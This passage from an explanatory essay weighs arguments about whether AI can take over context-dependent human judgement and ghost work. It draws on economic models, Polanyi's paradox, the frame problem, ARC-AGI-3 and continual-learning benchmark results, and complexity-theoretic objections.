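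Restrepo expects labour's share of income, but not wages, to fall towards zero. He argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI, because otherwise they could set up a zone without AI and work as they used to. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that this argument compares full automation with no automation. Workers today are somewhere in between, so full automation could leave them worse off than they are now.

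Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing power will grow as Restrepo assumes. Yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018, though the chips that run AI have kept improving for longer. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for some visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. A study by Li and colleagues, including Thompson, suggests that such estimates depend heavily on whether each company has to pay for its own system. Thompson and colleagues also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more computing would have. They expect algorithms to reach limits too, but gains that large could make up for slower progress in chips for a long time.

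In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), Marc Bara of the Esade business school in Barcelona accepts most of Restrepo's model but separates physical work from mental work. In his model, physical tasks that people find easy, such as handling objects, need far more computing than mathematics or logic. If computing power stops growing, or if some essential physical work is impossible to automate, people keep a fixed share of income. In his example, where mental and physical work count equally, that share is half.

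The example also shows how long the delay could be if physical work can be automated but needs far more computing than mental work. Bara assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of mental work, and that computing power grows by about 22 per cent a year. Machines can then do all the mental work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. If computing power doubled every year instead, they could do all the physical work after about 27 years.

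These dates are not forecasts. The example has only half a million full-time workers. Bara gives the world's computing capacity as 10²² operations a second in his introduction but uses the same number as operations a year in the example. Converting the figure to operations a year, and changing nothing else, moves the date for physical work from 92 years away to about 6. The reasoning doesn't depend on these numbers, though, and it fits driverless taxis, where better driving software would still leave most of the cleaning and handling at Waymo's depots to be done.

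In Bara's model, machines take over mental work before physical work. Ghost work such as labelling pictures, reviewing posts and checking receipts is done on a screen, so it counts as mental work and would be automated early. The physical jobs that last longest are mostly not ghost work, because customers already know that people do them.

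## Can context-dependent judgement be automated in general?

Restrepo's economic model assumes that AI will be able to do every kind of work once it has enough computing power. Some philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued that context-dependent judgement is an exception. Their arguments bear on three questions, which may have different answers:

- Can a machine match people while conditions stay the same?
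- Can it keep up when conditions change, without fresh answers from people?
- Can the need for human input disappear altogether?

A moderation model that judges today's posts as well as reviewers do has matched people under fixed conditions, but it may misjudge posts that use next month's slang. A model that learned new slang by itself would still apply rules that somebody at the platform had chosen.

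### Knowing more than we can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example of driving, which nobody learns by studying the theory of the motor car. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist David Autor (2014) named this Polanyi's paradox and explained that a conventional program is a list of instructions, so a programmer has to understand every step of a task before a computer can do it. Nobody can write out the steps for recognising a bird from a glimpse or cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl. The economist J. Bradford DeLong (2019) stated the conclusion in its strongest form, that robots "cannot do what humans cannot tell them to do".

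The best reply is that a machine can learn from examples without anyone stating the rules. Autor illustrated this with chairs. If a programmer defines a chair as something with legs, a seat and a back, the program will miss chairs without backs, and if the programmer makes the back optional, it will accept tables. A learning program instead receives thousands of pictures that people have labelled and works out which features make "chair" more likely. Image recognition and text labelling have since shown that tacit knowledge doesn't stop a machine from matching people under fixed conditions. But the machine still needs examples or other feedback, which people supplied in both fields.

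Autor described a second way round the paradox, environmental control, in which engineers simplify the surroundings until the task needs little judgement. Cars can't cross most natural ground, so people paved roads for them. Robots in Amazon's warehouses carried whole shelves to human workers, who did the difficult job of picking out the goods. Google's driverless car of 2014 relied on maps that people had prepared by hand, and it called on its human operator when, for example, a police officer was directing traffic where the map had a traffic light.

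Several of the systems described earlier also depend on a controlled environment. Amazon's checkout technology suits a kiosk with a short menu better than a large grocery store, Waymo doesn't run driverless cars in California when snow is widespread, and the Remote Labor Index gives each agent a complete brief. Success under these conditions is weak evidence that a machine can handle context, because engineers have removed much of it. People can still lose their jobs to these systems, since a company cares whether the result of the simplified task is good enough to sell.

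### What counts as relevant

A second argument is that nobody can list in advance which circumstances will matter. It grew out of the frame problem, a technical difficulty in logic that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of an object that somebody paints blue and then moves to the garden. If a program has only the rules that painting changes an object's colour and moving changes its position, it can deduce that the object is in the garden. It can't deduce that the object is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving changes colour.

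The programmer therefore has to add that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and write a similar statement for almost every combination of an action and a property. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that means nearly 100,000 statements about what doesn't change. Logicians have more or less solved this version with a default rule that nothing changes without evidence that it has.

Philosophers saw a harder problem behind it. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, any spoon in the cup moves too. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the shelf where the cup stood matters instead. Jerry Fodor argued that, in principle, anything could turn out to be relevant. Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules for recognising each context would not help, because such rules have to pick out the relevant features,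 and which features are relevant depends on a broader context. The programmer therefore faces "a regress of contexts". Choosing a wedding venue, an example from Gray and Suri, is hard for similar reasons.

One early reply was that people also overlook things, so a machine need not consider everything either. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain how to decide where the machine should stop looking.

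The anthropologist Lucy Suchman reached a related conclusion in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), which studied newcomers using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system followed a plan of what users would do and could detect only actions that changed the state of the machine, such as opening a cover. When users misunderstood an instruction and discussed what to try next, the system could not detect this and carried on with the plan. Suchman argued that people use plans as a guide, but that what they do depends on the circumstances they meet.

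Dreyfus's regress is a serious problem for a programmer who has to write rules for what is relevant, but nobody has to write such rules for a language model. The model takes in a long stretch of text, and as it produces each word, it gives every earlier word a weight that depends on what it learned in training. A user can paste in a rule, a complaint and fifty earlier messages without saying which of them matters. Training has drawn the boundary that Fodor asked about, though not necessarily in the right place. Philosophers disagree about whether the frame problem applies to neural networks such as language models, but for automation it matters more how often the learned weights pick out the wrong things.

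They still do so sometimes, as when GPT-6 Astra overlooked its own output limit in the pilot experiment for Epoch AI.

Better weighting can't make up for missing context. The help system on the photocopier Suchman studied failed partly because it had no access to the users' conversation. Similarly, a model can't tell whether "you're dead on Saturday" is a joke between footballers if it receives only the comment. An agent can look for more context, such as the two users' earlier messages, but only if the company has the records and lets the agent read them.

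### Games with hidden rules

Some researchers have argued that language models handle context only when it resembles their training data. The textbook Deep Learning with Python says that a model is "helpless" when given something with no direct equivalent in that data. Its author François Chollet also created the ARC tests, which use puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

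Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to full marks within 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*.

| 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

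The results depend partly on what a model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9 per cent when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next.

ARC Prize, which runs the test, had expected models to need many more moves than people even once they could finish the games. Its baseline was the median number of moves people took to complete each level, based on about 500 members of the public. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than this on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The model invented a shorthand for the rules it discovered and used it to plan ahead. This is strong evidence against the claim that models are helpless in new situations.

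The games are still much simpler than most work. Their rules never change, the same move always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal. ARC Prize itself says the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model improves when it plays the same game repeatedly. Its 20 text games have rules that contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard does not. Players had five attempts at most games and ten at the hardest.

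| | Best score reached | Average over all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best person | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Three best people | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 |

The best person reached a higher peak than any model, but the best models did better on average. The comparison favours people, because the researchers picked the top players by their peak scores after the games. The three best people together had a slightly lower peak than Claude Opus 5.5.

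The models tended to stop exploring once they had a strategy that partly worked, while the best people tried more varied moves. In a game about running a haunted inn, a model learned which rooms were safe for which guests but failed to plan ahead, so a later guest had no safe room.

### Learning at work

At work, unlike in games, experience of one assignment is supposed to help with the next. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains tests in six fields, including programming and forecasting disease outbreaks. In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels. Halfway through, the database's structure changes, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

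To separate learning from general ability, they compared each system with a copy of itself that started every question afresh. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that memory delivers:

gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of the 60 points available, or 25 per cent. The best system tested achieved about that. Models often kept relying on mistaken early conclusions even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. This looks like the inflexibility that Dreyfus expected, but the models were from the generation that scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so the result is probably out of date.

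*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested somewhat newer models on work from 89 professional roles. Its 120 tasks each have five levels, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next. Later levels require things the agent should have learned in earlier ones, such as a client's preferences or how to use a particular tool. Claude Opus 5, the best model, passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and completed 23.3 per cent of the tasks.

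These figures understate how well the agent did on individual assignments, because failing one level also counts as failing all the later ones. An agent that passed three quarters of the levels it reached would clear about 46 per cent of all levels and complete 24 per cent of the tasks, almost the same as the reported result. So Opus 5 probably passed about three out of four assignments it attempted, which is still too unreliable for most employers to leave it unsupervised. Telling agents what was wrong and letting them try once more added a median of only 5.3 percentage points. Opus 5 scored 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so models that now score nearly 100 per cent on that benchmark may also do better on these tasks.

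Asawa and colleagues found that agents did better when they kept the full record of past work than when they used systems designed to manage memory. In the games with hidden rules, the full record also beat the summarising methods for one of the models, Kimi K3. An agent that summarises must decide what is relevant before it knows what the next task will be. In a game about making gems, one agent saw a combination of ingredients fail and wrote itself a rule against many similar combinations, including one that would have worked. An agent that keeps the full record can decide later what is relevant, but this takes more computing.

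### When the right answer changes

An agent can learn a new game by trying things, because the game shows it the result. Drift is harder when nothing in the cases themselves indicates that the right answer has changed. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how many mistakes a model can make when it moves from old cases to new ones. Leaving out an allowance for the size of the samples, it is:

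new error ≤ old error + ½ × (difference between old and new inputs) + λ

The difference between inputs measures how much the new cases differ from the old ones, as far as this type of model can distinguish them. Researchers can estimate it without labels, roughly by training a program to tell old cases from new. The last term, λ (lambda), is the smallest sum of the error rates on old and new cases that any single model of that type can have.

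Suppose a platform changes its rule on insults. The posts look exactly as they did last month, but 10 per cent of them now have a different right answer:

1. The inputs are the same, so the middle term is zero.
2. A model that judges a post by its text alone gives the same answer in both months. On each post whose right answer changed, it must be wrong in one month or the other.
3. The combined error of any such model is therefore at least 10 per cent, so λ is at least 10 per cent.
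4. A model that was wrong on 2 per cent of posts last month is now wrong on between 8 and 12 per cent.

The platform could collect a billion unlabelled posts without discovering this, because the posts have not changed. Ben-David and colleagues noted that estimating λ in general requires new labels, and that anyone with enough of them to estimate it accurately would not need the old model.

Noticing the change takes little work. If people label 100 new posts, they will find about two mistakes if the model's error rate is still 2 per cent, and about ten if it has risen to 10 per cent. A platform that investigates whenever it finds six or more mistakes would catch the change 94 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm less than 2 per cent of the time.

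Repairing the model takes more labels. In an example based on sorting product reviews by sentiment, Ben-David and colleagues calculated that a simple model, which counts 1,600 common words and phrases, stops benefiting from old data at about 3,130 new labels. Beyond that point, even an unlimited supply of old labels would make the model worse. At 30 seconds each, that many new labels take about 26 hours. The formula leaves out some constants, so the number is a rough guide, and a pretrained language model may need far fewer.

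A language model can avoid the problem if its input includes the new rule along with the post, as when OpenAI used GPT-4 for moderation. The input then changes with the rule even when the post stays the same, so one model can be right in both months and λ can fall to zero. The information still comes from the person who wrote the rule.

In other cases, people have already written about the change for their own reasons. A phrase rarely takes on a new meaning without somebody discussing it. Today a model with access to the day's news could probably explain a hashtag like the one about "binders full of women" without a worker's help.

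*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) studied this kind of updating with four copies of Wikipedia, made between November 2025 and February 2026. Wikipedia's editors had already found out which facts had changed. The researchers trained a small language model on the changed facts, then checked whether it had learned them without losing facts that had stayed the same. They call this the language-model version of the frame problem, because the model has to work out which of its beliefs are out of date. No method was best at everything. Training a model to stay close to its earlier answers preserved old knowledge but made it slow to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, replaced them best but was sensitive to errors in the rewards. The study used one model, much smaller than the leading ones, so the trade-off may be less sharp for those.

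The best reply to the argument from drift is that people need feedback too. A reviewer who returns from a month's leave will enforce the old rule on insults until a colleague mentions the new one. Kala, too, had to ask her sons about "chick flick". People have the advantage of living among others who correct them, usually without pay. Companies can give software some of this feedback through user reports, appeals and corrections from staff.

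Software may even make better use of each correction than human reviewers do. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents that store lessons from feedback without changing the underlying model, and found that other models could also use those lessons. A company could therefore correct one agent and pass the lesson to all the others, whereas it has to tell every reviewer about a new rule.

Some feedback needs no people, such as whether code runs or a delivery arrives. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) suggests that training on rewards a program can check can improve how agents use their experience. Where such feedback is available, a machine can in principle keep up with drift without human help. It can't do so where the answer depends on people's opinions or unrecorded decisions.

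### A proof that learning is too hard

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argued that machines can't learn to behave like people even under fixed conditions, because the computation would take too long. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She has examples of what people did in particular situations, and she wants a program, within a fixed length limit, that chooses human-like behaviour at least slightly more often than chance. They call this task AI-by-Learning.

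The proof starts from a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows too fast for any computer as the problem gets larger. In this problem, somebody has a source of questions with yes-or-no answers. Either some short program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to find out which. The argument then goes as follows:

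1. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give her method the questions and answers, and test the program it produces on new questions.
3. If the program beats guessing, a short program that predicts the answers exists. If it doesn't, no such program exists.
4. Her method would therefore solve the intractable problem quickly. Since that is impossible, or believed to be, she can't have a fast method.

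Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the second step. That step allows questions and answers from almost any source, but a method for learning human behaviour only has to work on human behaviour. If a method did that but failed on the arbitrary questions, the proof would not hold.

He shows how much this matters by replacing "human behaviour" with "the pictures in ImageNet". Nothing else in the proof has to change, so it would also show that programs can't learn to sort those pictures, although programs learned to do this years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. These tasks are learnable because their data have structure. Pictures consist of objects and objects have parts, and a suitable program can exploit this. Human behaviour is structured too. For example,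 chess players nearly always make legal moves.

A defender of the proof could reply that people can carry out any procedure step by step, so human behaviour includes functions as arbitrary as the proof needs. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people can hold only a little in their heads and use pen and paper for the rest. If the examples include the written steps, learning becomes easier. If they leave the steps out, the problem may be impossible, but only for the uninteresting reason that the data lack necessary information, just as nobody could learn to predict coded messages from data that omit the secret key.

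The objection succeeds against the proof as it stands, leaving only the well-known result that no method can quickly learn everything. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable, and says that a repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like" and a mathematical description of the data. Even a repaired proof would have little bearing on ghost work, because a company that wants to check receipts or review posts doesn't need a machine that behaves like a person in every situation.

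### Answers that people decide

Some answers are right only because somebody wants them or has decided on them. A couple's preferences determine which wedding venue is best for them, and a platform's managers determine whether its rules allow an insult. A model might predict either choice very accurately, but if the couple change their minds, its prediction is wrong. On this argument from authority, people have to be consulted however capable machines become.

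Prediction can still replace much of the consultation. A planner who knows a couple well can narrow a hundred venues down to two, and software could do the same. People can also delegate by telling the software to choose whatever it thinks they would like. People who do this need to be asked only whether to delegate and whether to take the decision back. The argument shows that some human input remains as long as people want the final say, but not how much.

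The amount of human work depends mostly on whether people set rules or judge individual cases. The table uses invented times for a hypothetical platform that makes 100 million moderation decisions a year, and assumes a working year of 1,700 hours.

| What people do | Number a year | Time for each | Hours a year | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise rules, with ten people spending two days on each | 200 | 160 hours | 32,000 | 19 |
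| Label samples to check the software | 240,000 | 30 seconds | 2,000 | 1 |
| Decide appeals against 1 per cent of decisions | 1 million | 5 minutes | 83,000 | 49 |
| Make every decision | 100 million | 30 seconds | 833,000 | 490 |

If the number of decisions grew tenfold, the work on rules could stay the same, because a rule covers any number of posts. But appeals would grow with the number of decisions. Human authority therefore protects many jobs only where people keep individual decisions for themselves, as EU law requires for complaints against platforms. Elsewhere, it preserves a few influential jobs.

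Much of the remaining input isn't paid work either. The couple choosing a venue are customers, and a user who explains a joke in an appeal isn't paid. Ghost work, which is paid, could therefore disappear even if human input is always needed.

### People as proof that it is possible

The simplest argument that machines could make context-dependent judgements is that people make them and people are physical systems, so engineers could in principle build another physical system that does whatever a person does. The argument doesn't depend on any current technology, so the failures of today's models don't count against it.

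Someone who thinks the mind is not physical will reject the second step. Others may accept all three steps but reply that judgement requires a body, or years of growing up among other people. Dreyfus, who held a view of this kind, thought a machine would need a sense of what matters that comes from past experience, and he looked to theories of how the brain works for a better model than lists of facts. But a machine could have a body and a history too, so these requirements limit how such a machine could be built without making it impossible.

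The argument shows that a machine could match people under fixed conditions, and that it could keep up with change if it had the feedback people get. It doesn't show that a machine could keep up without people, because no person keeps up alone. People learn what counts as rude, fair or finished from one another, and someone who spent ten years alone would come back with outdated judgement.

It also shows very little about cost. ARC Prize notes that a brain uses about 20 watts, so the energy for a 90-minute session of ARC Prize's games would cost about 0.6 cents at ordinary electricity prices. OpenAI's model cost about $19,000 to run on the whole set of games in its best attempt. The figures measure different things, because a company's prices cover far more than electricity, and people also need food, housing and about twenty years of upbringing. But the comparison suggests that physics allows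 much cheaper judgement than today's machines provide. Engineers would still have to work out how to build such a machine, and van Rooij and colleagues could accept the whole argument while holding that finding the design takes too long.

We also can't get a date from the argument, because it was just as good in 1969, when McCarthy and Hayes described the frame problem, as it is now. Forecasts have to rest on measured progress, which can be sudden. Models went from under 1 per cent to nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-3 in about four months. The tests of learning at work date only from 2026 and have used different tasks and models, so we can't yet tell from them how fast machines are improving at it.
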